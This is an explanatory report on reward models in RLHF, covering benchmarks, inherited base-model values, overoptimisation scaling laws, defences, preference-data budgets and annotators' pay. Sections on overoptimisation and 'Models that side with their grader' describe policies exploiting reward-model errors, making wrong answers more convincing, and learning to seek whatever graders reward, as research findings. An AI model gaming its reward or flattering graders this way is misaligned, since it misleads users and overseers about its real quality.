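The assistants in the table are several generations old, so today's models may well score higher. The pattern across subjects is more informative. The Skywork model was nearly perfect at spotting a response that wandered off topic, but it often missed a broken instruction such as "Answer without the letter u". A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee stability. The same model led the table of searched reversals, where a rewording could overturn 41% of its correct verdicts on harmlessness.

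The benchmark measures whether a reward model favours correct responses, as judged by automatic checks, AI judges and the researchers, rather than the responses annotators prefer. A reward model that accurately reproduced annotators' preference for confident errors would therefore score badly. A low score can reflect faults in the annotators' judgement or in the reward model, but it doesn't show which.

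### Whether benchmark scores predict the trained model

Developers need to know whether a reward model with a higher benchmark score will produce a better assistant. Malik and colleagues tested this in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one, with no further training. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to problems in maths, programming, general knowledge and other subjects. The quality of the choices correlated very strongly with the benchmark score (0.87).

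Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The team used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models produced weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all produced policies about as good as the DPO version. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse than these because they came from a different branch of the policy's model family. Policies were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

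*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF. Developers may have been tuning their models to the benchmark by then. Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself. Their PPO experiments used only one starting policy, so the importance of a shared origin may vary.

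### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model can get some of its preferences from the pretrained model it is built on, as well as from annotators. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama favoured "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

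The new study covered ten leading reward models and 54 variations of the question. It used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "friends"). Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as expected if the models really differ in what they value. The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical standard. The same pattern appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, including versions that had only been pretrained.

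They then trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. When they varied the amount of data, the two became close only with roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many. A large gap also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

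Users don't normally ask abstract questions that call for one-word answers, and the experiments do not measure how much these differences affect an assistant's advice. They do show that preference data adjusts values the base model already has. Many public datasets have well under 100,000 comparisons (HelpSteer3 has 40,476), so even a developer who recruits annotators carefully may train an assistant that keeps some of the base model's values.

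### Overoptimisation

A reward model can be accurate on nearly every response and still be a poor target for training, because optimisation favours the responses it overrates, even when these are too rare to matter on a test set. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a quirk that the reward model wrongly scores above everything else. A single random response has a 0.1% chance of containing the quirk. If the assistant writes 1,000 responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, the chance that the chosen response contains the quirk is 63%.

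Measuring the damage from overoptimisation with human annotators would require a huge number of judgements, because researchers have to assess the policy's real quality at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of the annotators. This "gold-standard" model came from the work on InstructGPT and had 6 billion parameters. The researchers used it to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised responses against a smaller model and scored the results with the gold-standard model, treating its score as the true quality.

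The true score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. For best-of-n sampling, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

In both formulas, $a$ reflects how quickly optimisation improves the responses at first, and $b$ reflects how strongly the reward model's errors counteract that improvement. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

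For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it is possible to work out where the decline begins. The true score peaks at $d = a/2b$. With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, that means $d = 2$, or a divergence of 4:

| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
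| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 16 responses achieves 90% of the possible improvement, and choosing from 60,000 gives about the same true quality as choosing from four.

In reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, so the position of the peak is very sensitive to $b$. Gao and colleagues found that $a$ stayed nearly constant as the reward model grew, so larger reward models helped by lowering $b$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the true score peaks at 1.36, at a divergence ($d^2$) of 7.4. Reducing $b$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a divergence of 20. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training before quality declines.

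More comparisons also raised the true score and reduced overoptimisation, although Gao and colleagues found no equally simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times did not help. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because its responses were better to begin with, but it did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one did. The true scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence.

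If the reward model's score were the true score plus random, bell-shaped noise, part of every apparent gain would be false, and half would be if noise and quality varied equally. But the true score would still rise with the reward model's score. In the experiments it fell, so at least some of the reward model's errors must be more harmful, such as giving high scores to features only because it rarely saw them in training.

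### What later work changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing formula for the amount of data. They imagine a large pool of possible responses whose true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, with a share $p$ of the pool relevant to any one prompt. For $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the average improvement cannot exceed

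$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The part with $M$ arises because a dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses and contains no information about the rest. Even if the comparisons identified the best relevant response perfectly, the expected maximum of that many draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The part with $K$ limits the improvement from moving a given distance from the starting policy, whatever the data.

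The formula implies steeply diminishing returns from more data. If 1% of responses are relevant to a given prompt, 100,000 comparisons allow an improvement of up to 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 4.45, only 14% more for ten times the data. The useful limit on divergence also rises slowly, from 7.6 to 9.9. Letting the policy diverge further brings no gain on average and risks overoptimisation.

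To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold-standard reward model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root-of-logarithm pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation, including when the labels contained random errors. This agrees with the early, rising part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where the true score grew roughly with the square root of the divergence. The formula gives an upper limit, so it does not describe how fast quality falls when a policy is optimised too far. DPO has the same problem even though it leaves out the reward model. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Rafailov and others that found the same rise and fall in methods of that kind.

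Both sets of experiments used a reward model in place of human annotators. They measure how far a policy can exploit differences between a reward model and its labeller, but not how far it can exploit the labeller's own mistakes. When the labellers are people, a policy can also raise its score by exploiting their mistakes, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, where wrong answers became more convincing. Even unlimited data and a reward model that perfectly matched the annotators' judgments would not prevent this.

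### Models that side with their grader

A policy can exploit a reward model without representing the grader, because training makes any high-scoring behaviour more common. A more serious possibility, which researchers call reward-seeking, is that the policy learns to work out what its grader will reward and to act on that.

Curves like those of Gao and colleagues show only how the responses score, so they cannot distinguish the two. The difference still matters for human preference data. If a model acquired this habit in other training and people then graded its responses, it would tend to give them whatever they approve of, which could make sycophancy harder to remove one example at a time. Later fine-tuning can weaken behaviour that earlier training produced, so the habit need not be permanent.

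### Defences against exploitation

The KL penalty is the easiest defence to apply and the most common. But Gao and colleagues found that, at any given divergence, a policy trained with the penalty was no better than one trained without it. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, so stopping early would have done as well. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The right strength for the penalty is also hard to choose. Reinforcement learning used much more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, so a divergence limit that suits one method is wrong for the other. Gao and colleagues could find the peak with their gold-standard model. A developer working with real preferences has to find it by asking people to judge responses from several stages of training, so human comparisons are still needed to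 check the policy after the reward model is finished.

Penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model does not protect against faults that the starting model already has. Christian and colleagues point out that the policy and the reward model may have inherited the same values, in which case the reward and the penalty both favour those values.

An ensemble uses several reward models and takes their average score, or the lowest one. A policy then has to find a response that they all wrongly favour. If each of two reward models wrongly favours one response in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, both wrongly favour only one in a million. But reward models trained on the same comparisons share the annotators' biases, and those built on the same base model share its values, so their errors are related. A 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles "mitigate but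 do not eliminate reward hacking". Using different base models should make the errors more independent, but it may also make the reward models worse at training the policy. Malik and colleagues found this even with reward models from another branch of the policy's own model family.

Fresh comparisons deal with the cause more directly, because they include the bloated or strange text that the current policy has learned to produce. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues tested this, since both used comparisons collected before optimisation began. Their results suggest why fresh comparisons should be more effective than buying more of the same data, whose value grows slowly. They were Meta's main defence for Llama 2, but they are also the most expensive one, and they cannot correct an error that the annotators would make again.

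Causal augmentation tries to teach a reward model which features matter, using extra pairs written by a language model. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a language model first lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse, producing pairs with a known winner. The researchers also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the reward model learns not to prefer one for its length or style. Unlike correcting for length alone, this method doesn't require anyone to list the misleading features in advance.

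The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with a gain of 13% on safety, and made the reward model more robust to the alterations in reWordBench. It also improved best-of-n sampling, including with large numbers of responses, where rare errors are most likely to surface. These are good results for a method that needs no new human labels. However, best-of-n sampling only selects from responses the model would already write, so it is a less complete test than reinforcement learning, which can move the policy much further from its starting point. The language model's list of qualities also determines what counts as a good answer, and the reward model may learn to ignore any value missing from that list.

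## Budgeting for preference data

Fresh comparisons are the most direct defence against overoptimisation, but a developer has to pay for them again as the model changes. Developers often buy them from a data vendor, a company that recruits annotators and sells their work. The vendor's bill is roughly

$$\text{bill} = \frac{N}{1-d} \times k \times t \times w \times \frac{1}{1-g}$$

where $N$ is the number of usable comparisons the developer wants, $d$ the share of pairs it will discard, $k$ the average number of judgements on each pair, $t$ the hours that one judgement takes and $w$ the annotators' hourly pay. The vendor's gross margin, $g$, is the share of the price left over after it has paid the annotators. The developer also pays its own staff to write instructions, check batches and retrain the model.

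### Two worked budgets

The two budgets below are each for 100,000 usable comparisons. In one, general annotators compare answers to everyday requests. In the other, specialists compare answers in a field such as medicine or law.

| Item | General | Specialist | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | Assumption |
| Hourly pay | $20 | $100 | Assumption |
| Judgements per pair | 1.25 | 1.25 | Assumption: a second person judges one pair in four |
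| Pairs discarded | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | Assumption: half of the first two of six equal batches |
| Vendor's gross margin | One-third | One-third | Mercor's margin in 2026, assumed to apply to comparisons |
| Developer's staff | $300,000 | $300,000 | Assumption: three people for three months, at $400,000 a year each |

The vendor's margin is the only figure in this budget that comes from a company's accounts. The vendor Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals to train and test AI models. It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of its financial documents. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

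These assumptions give the following costs:

| | General | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Judgements | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Hours of work | 12,500 | 37,500 |
| Annotators' pay | $250,000 | $3.75 million |
| Vendor's bill | $375,000 | $5.63 million |
| Total with staff | $675,000 | $5.93 million |
| Vendor's bill per usable comparison | $3.75 | $56.25 |
| Total per usable comparison | $6.75 | $59.25 |

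The specialists' bill is 15 times as high because they take three times as long and earn five times as much per hour. Staff time makes up 44% of the general budget, so halving the general annotators' pay to $10 an hour would cut the total by only 28%, before counting any loss of quality.

Having three people judge every pair would raise the general bill to $900,000 and the specialist bill to $13.5 million. Asking a third person only when the first two disagree would produce the same labels and cut the general bill to about $680,000.

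Buying more pairs also has limits. A million general comparisons would cost $3.75 million on these assumptions, but in the earlier example from Aouad and colleagues, where 1% of responses are relevant to any one prompt, that larger dataset raises the ceiling on improvement by only 14%.

A developer who plans several years of purchases should also allow for changes in the vendor's margin. Mercor forecasts a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. It expects the increase to come from its growing size and a different mix of business, so the price of an ordinary comparison may not rise. If Mercor instead reached 56% only by charging more, the general bill would rise to $568,000 with no increase in annotators' pay.

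### Published prices

Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and gives no price per comparison. His example of a small contract, about $500,000 over six weeks, is close to the general budget. At the prices above, it would buy 133,000 general comparisons or 8,900 specialist ones. This check is rough because the example does not specify the number of comparisons or the type of annotator. A trial order is also a poor guide to later prices, because vendors often discount the first batches to win customers.

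The hourly rate for general annotators falls within the $1 to $50 range for data annotation that *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) cites from 2023 reporting. In the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, the crowd workers earned £0.60 a pair, roughly half the $1.67 the general budget allows for one judgement, and missed most of the factual errors. A developer who wants the answers checked will probably have to pay for more time.

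The specialist budget is much less certain. Listings for AI training work in October 2026 offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, with lower maximums for other specialists, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026). The vendor's bill would be $22.5 million at $400 an hour, or at $100 an hour if each judgement took an hour. Experts needed slightly longer than that to compare professional documents for *GDPval*. If specialists charged $400 an hour and took an hour per judgement, the bill would be $90 million.

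*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, assumes that a human-labelled training example would cost $100. This is near the specialist price, but it is not a price that anyone paid. Most of the paper's examples are tasks with answers that a program can check, which involve different work from choosing between two responses.

Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would have cost about $5.3 million at the general price. That is a lot for a university but little for a company of Meta's size. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference datasets that they did not use to train their final models.

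### What the industry spends

Vendors' revenues are far larger than these budgets suggest. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, up 70% on the whole of 2025. That puts the 2025 figure at about $361 million. The revenue of two older vendors, Scale AI and Surge AI, was already larger in 2024:

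| Vendor | Period | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | About $870 million |
| Scale AI | 2025 | $2 billion (company's expectation) |
| Surge AI | 2024 | $1.2 billion |
| Mercor | 2025 | About $361 million |
| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million |

Mercor was growing quickly, and its June 2026 revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. About two-thirds of its revenue goes to contractors, so at that rate it would pay them about $1.3 billion a year.

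The best-known estimate of the industry's total cost is The Verge's, at about $10 billion a year in 2025. The Online Journalism Awards entry for that reporting, *The invisible labor of AI*, is worded so loosely that the whole sum could seem to go to Mercor, which is impossible given Mercor's revenue. The estimate looks high even for the whole industry, because Scale AI's expected revenue for 2025, Mercor's for the same year and Surge AI's for 2024 add up to less than $3.6 billion. The rest would have to come from growth at Surge AI, from smaller vendors and from people AI companies recruit themselves.

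These totals cover much more than comparisons. Vendors also sell demonstrations, tests of finished models, rubrics (written lists of criteria for grading a response) and training environments (simulated software where a model can practise tasks). Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs such environments, in July 2026. Lambert writes that developers now use human data other than preference data mainly for new prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do.

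None of the vendors' reported figures show how much of the money is spent on comparisons. Mercor's documents divide revenue by customer, and about 91% of it in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind assistants. At the general price, $10 billion would buy 2.7 billion comparisons, or nearly 1,900 datasets the size of Llama 2's. Even at the specialist price, it would buy 125 datasets of that size. So most of the money probably goes to work that costs much more per item than choosing the better of two responses.

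OpenAI's internal forecasts show its spending on training data falling from $500 million in the year of the forecast to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. The figures may include licences for existing text as well as annotators' work. The fall is hard to reconcile with Mercor's forecast that its annualised revenue would reach $2.8 billion by the end of 2026, although Mercor also expects to rely less on the makers of foundation models.

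### Human data against compute

Zhu and Kang argue that human data already costs more than the computing used to train leading models. They added up the 2024 revenues of vendors including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and found that the total was 3.1 times the cost of training six kinds of model released that year, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

The two sides of this ratio differ in scope. The revenue figure covers all of the vendors' customers and every kind of work they do. The compute figure covers only the final training run of each model, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge in their footnotes. It leaves out failed and experimental runs, research, the cost of serving users and the construction of data centres.

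At OpenAI alone, the omitted costs exceeded the revenue of the whole human-data industry. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates from press reports that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, plus $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Scale AI and Surge AI together took in about $2.1 billion that year. If their revenue made up nearly all of Zhu and Kang's total, the six final training runs cost only about $700 million. The ratio also excludes GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025 but probably trained in 2024. That model alone could have cost $700 million to train. Multiplying Epoch AI's low estimates of its cluster size, training time and price per chip-hour gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion.

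Zhu and Kang also report that data-labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the 88-fold figure largely to Mercor's growth and do not expect such growth to continue. The figure is hard to believe as a measure of total spending. If vendors earned a little over $2 billion in 2024, an 88-fold rise would mean they earned only about $24 million in total in 2023, when Scale AI had already been supplying annotators to OpenAI for years. An average of each company's growth rate would explain the figure better, because one small company can raise such an average enormously without adding much to total spending.

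Company accounts provide a stricter test. Few list human data separately, but it must fit within whatever a company spends on things other than compute. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax:

| Company | Period | Research and training compute | Compute for users | Everything else, including staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $120 million |
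| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $134 million |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.9 billion |

At Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, compute for research and training cost more than salaries, human data and everything else combined. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies published before selling shares in January 2026. Anthropic's are less certain because they come from press reports of its projections. MiniMax and Z.ai also report staff costs separately, and subtracting these shows that they could have spent at most $86 million and $48 million, respectively, on outside annotators.

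Anthropic's filing gives firmer figures for 2026. In the first half of the year, the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue of $16.286 billion plus an operating loss of $0.693 billion gives total operating costs of $16.979 billion, so everything else cost about $8.0 billion. Neither EconoTimes nor Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, gives a separate figure for human data, but it must have been far less than $8.0 billion, because that sum also includes staff. In the third quarter, compute rose to $9.863 billion and other costs came to about $7.7 billion, including roughly $2 billion to match donations.

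Even excluding the compute that serves customers, the filing does not support the claim, because it gives no reason to think that spending on human data has grown to several billion dollars. OpenAI's plans are also evidence against it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, more than three times The Verge's estimate of industry-wide spending on human data in 2025. The $500 million that OpenAI expected to spend on training data is a tenth of what it spent on research and training compute in 2024 and less than 2% of the $32 billion planned for 2026.

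*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) found that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although Zhu and Kang had expected growth in compute costs to slow. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

The claim is much stronger for a single stage of training. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 60 petaflop/s-days. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so at 40% of full speed the job would take 3,600 chip-hours, or about $7,200 at a typical rate of $2 an hour. The 33,000 rankings used to train the reward model would cost over $120,000 even if each took no longer than one general comparison, and ranking up to nine responses takes longer.

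Zhu and Kang make a similar point with two case studies. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, needed $360 of compute and 600 training examples, which would cost $60,000 at $100 each. MiniMax-M1 needed about $500,000 of compute for reinforcement learning on roughly 140,000 examples, which would cost $14 million at the same price. The $14 million is hypothetical, since developers can also take examples from other models, and it is only a tenth of what MiniMax spent on research and training compute in nine months. Paying people can still be the largest expense for a small team that adapts somebody else's model, but not for a company that trains its own base model, runs thousands of experiments and serves millions of users.

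### The cost of writing the pretraining text

Kandpal and Raffel make a similar-sounding claim about different labour. They estimate what it would cost to pay people to write the text used in pretraining, almost all of which developers have taken from the internet without paying. The claim in their title, that this *should* be the most expensive part of a language model, is about what developers owe rather than what they spend.

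If people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries, a word costs about a fifth of a cent and a trillion words cost $2.1 billion. At that rate, paying people to write the training text for any of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

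Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, although its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing. But the cost of replacing every word may not be the right measure of value either, since pretraining data contains a lot of text that nobody would commission. Their estimate doesn't belong in a budget for comparisons, because developers already pay for that work. The annotators in the general budget earn $20 an hour, five times the wage that Kandpal and Raffel assume.

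### What money does not buy quickly

Preference data can delay training even when it is cheap. The specialist budget requires 37,500 hours of work, and finishing in six weeks would take 625 specialists, each working ten hours a week alongside another job. General annotators working 20 hours a week could finish their 12,500 hours in the same time with a team of about 104. The specialists must all know the subject, be free at the same time and learn to apply the same instructions. Higher pay attracts more candidates, but it doesn't make them agree. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues still disagreed after practising together.

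The developer could instead give the specialists six months, which would reduce the team to about 144 people, but by then many of the comparisons would be out of date. Demonstrations are easier to schedule. Lambert notes that developers use them directly on a base model, so they do not have to come from the latest version of the assistant.

Vendors book their annotators far ahead, and Lambert says access to the best vendors depends partly on personal connections. They favour customers with large budgets or well-known names, and a new company may have to wait even when it can pay. Some vendors have delivered what they agreed to only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Vendors' standard contracts also often forbid customers to publish what they make with the data, such as an open dataset or model.

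Relying on one vendor also risks interruption. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by late July. A second vendor gives some protection, but its annotators need their own calibration and may use the same scale differently, as annotators from Scale AI and Translated did for HelpSteer3.

A developer with a fixed budget can reduce the problem of stale labels by buying smaller batches more often. Suppose it spends $500,000 on 133,000 general comparisons and divides them equally among six successive versions of the model, about 22,000 each. If 1% of responses are relevant to each prompt, the formula from Aouad and colleagues implies that this lowers the ceiling on improvement in any one round by only 12%. In return, five of the six versions get comparisons they would otherwise have lacked. But if every round needed the full $300,000 of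 preparation and checking, the developer would spend $1.8 million on staff to use $500,000 of labels. Frequent small batches therefore make sense mainly for a team that already has its instructions, training code and tests in place.

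## Paying and managing the people who label

Small batches of comparisons suit a developer whose model keeps changing, but they make annotators' work irregular. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor rely heavily on freelancers, whom they can take on for one project and let go when it ends.

### From the developer to the annotator

The developer tells a vendor what data it wants, how much and by when. The vendor recruits the annotators and often runs the website where they work. Scale AI runs Outlier, where freelancers write prompts, rank chatbot responses and correct mistakes for a set amount per task, according to Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026). Outlier has more than 900,000 workers, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, an announcement by the Vienna privacy group noyb. That total does not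 show how many have work at any one time. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

Vendors may use outside recruiters to advertise the jobs and staffing firms to handle contracts. The vendor usually sets the pay, hands out the tasks and decides who keeps access to them. The developer influences these decisions through the price it agrees to and the deadline it sets, and it can stop a project. Annotators can often choose when to log in, but they earn nothing from a project that has no tasks.

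Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next*, which The Verge published in March 2026. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language version, begins with a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her marketing work to AI. She answered a recruiter's advertisement, had an interview with an AI called Melvin, and agreed to a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Mercor then added her to a project where several hundred people were writing prompts and ideal answers. Her supervisors called the developer only "the client" and did not explain what the data was for.

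The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Mercor soon offered her another project, grading chatbot conversations. The offer arrived on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before an introductory video call. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

### The Kenyan workers at Sama

The best-known report on annotators' pay, Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (TIME, 2023), describes about three dozen people in Nairobi who read passages about sexual abuse, violence and self-harm and sorted them into categories. OpenAI used their labels to train a filter that detects harmful text. These workers did not compare responses, and a separate group of contractors ranked responses for InstructGPT.

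Sama, an outsourcing company, employed the workers. Perrigo found that they took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered offices, benefits, managers and quality checks. The workers received at most 16% of OpenAI's payment on Perrigo's figures, or 30% on Sama's. Mercor passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to its freelancers, but it doesn't have to provide them with offices.

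Sama and the workers also disagreed about the workload. Workers told TIME they had to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama put the number at 70, or one every eight minutes or so. Some passages were over 1,000 words long. All four workers TIME interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support, although the contract price OpenAI had accepted limited what Sama could spend on either.

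### Advertised rates and actual earnings

The most useful pay figures for general annotators in the United States come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the campaign group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union for people who work for Google's parent company. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. The survey covered several kinds of data work, including rating Google's search results, so $15 is not specifically the rate for comparing chatbot responses.

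Advertised rates are often much higher. Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI worker, alleged that the company recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to reduce their pay, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). The specialist rates below come from job advertisements that Bloomberg reported and PYMNTS summarised in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

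| Work | Place and date | Hourly pay | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling harmful text | Nairobi, 2021–22 | $1.32 to $2 | Take-home pay found by TIME |
| General data work | US, 2025 | $15 | Survey median |
| Tasks on Outlier | US, lawsuit of 2024 | $25 to $40 | Promise alleged by McKinney |
| Copywriting for AI training | Online, by March 2026 | $45 or more | Advertisement Katya saw |
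| Software engineering | Online, October 2026 | Up to $120 | Advertisement |
| Condensed matter physics | Online, October 2026 | $170 | Advertisement |
| Civil rights law | Online, October 2026 | Up to $400 | Advertisement |

At the top advertised rate for lawyers, $400 an hour, one hour of work would pay almost as much as the median respondent earns in a week ($435). EconoTimes reports that one radiologist earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. But advertised rates don't include how many hours of work are available, and a lawyer who gets three hours a month at $400 earns less than the median respondent.

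Some people earn a good living from this work. In a passage that Longreads quotes, Dzieza mentions a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. At $45 an hour, that would take 51 hours a week, so the playwright must have had a higher rate or worked long hours. Dzieza attributes such earnings to luck, speed, the right expertise and good scores on productivity measures that the platforms do not explain.

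### Unpaid time and short deadlines

In the union survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. For someone with the median pay and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting a week would reduce the effective hourly rate from $15 to $13.59, and eight would reduce it to $11.76.

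Waiting for tasks also makes it hard to plan the rest of the day. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes a Verge account of workers who rejoiced when they were told at 7 p.m. that tasks were coming. One asked how long the tasks would last, and another said, "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not." Nobody answered, so the workers exchanged tips on staying awake.

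Many platforms also give each task an estimated time. More than half of the respondents given such estimates felt the time was often too short to complete the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

The survey comes from organisations that campaign for these workers, and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer it. Even a random sample of 160 people would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points on a figure near 50%. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the whole American workforce, but they show that unpaid waiting and rushed tasks are common enough that many cases turned up even in a small survey.

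Pay can also fall between projects. Tangermann, in *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*, cites reporting that Mercor abruptly dismissed thousands of data labellers in 2025, then rehired them for a similar project at considerably lower pay.

### Lawsuits over employment status and wages

Most of the lawsuits in the United States turn on whether annotators are independent contractors or employees. In California, employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime, breaks and repayment of their expenses, while contractors are not. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker:

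- is free from the company's control;
- does work outside the company's usual business; and
- has an independent business of the same kind.

McKinney sued Scale AI in December 2024. According to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, he alleged that the company took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, cut their pay when a task took longer than estimated and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice. Scale AI would have had particular trouble with the second condition, because producing labelled data is its usual business.

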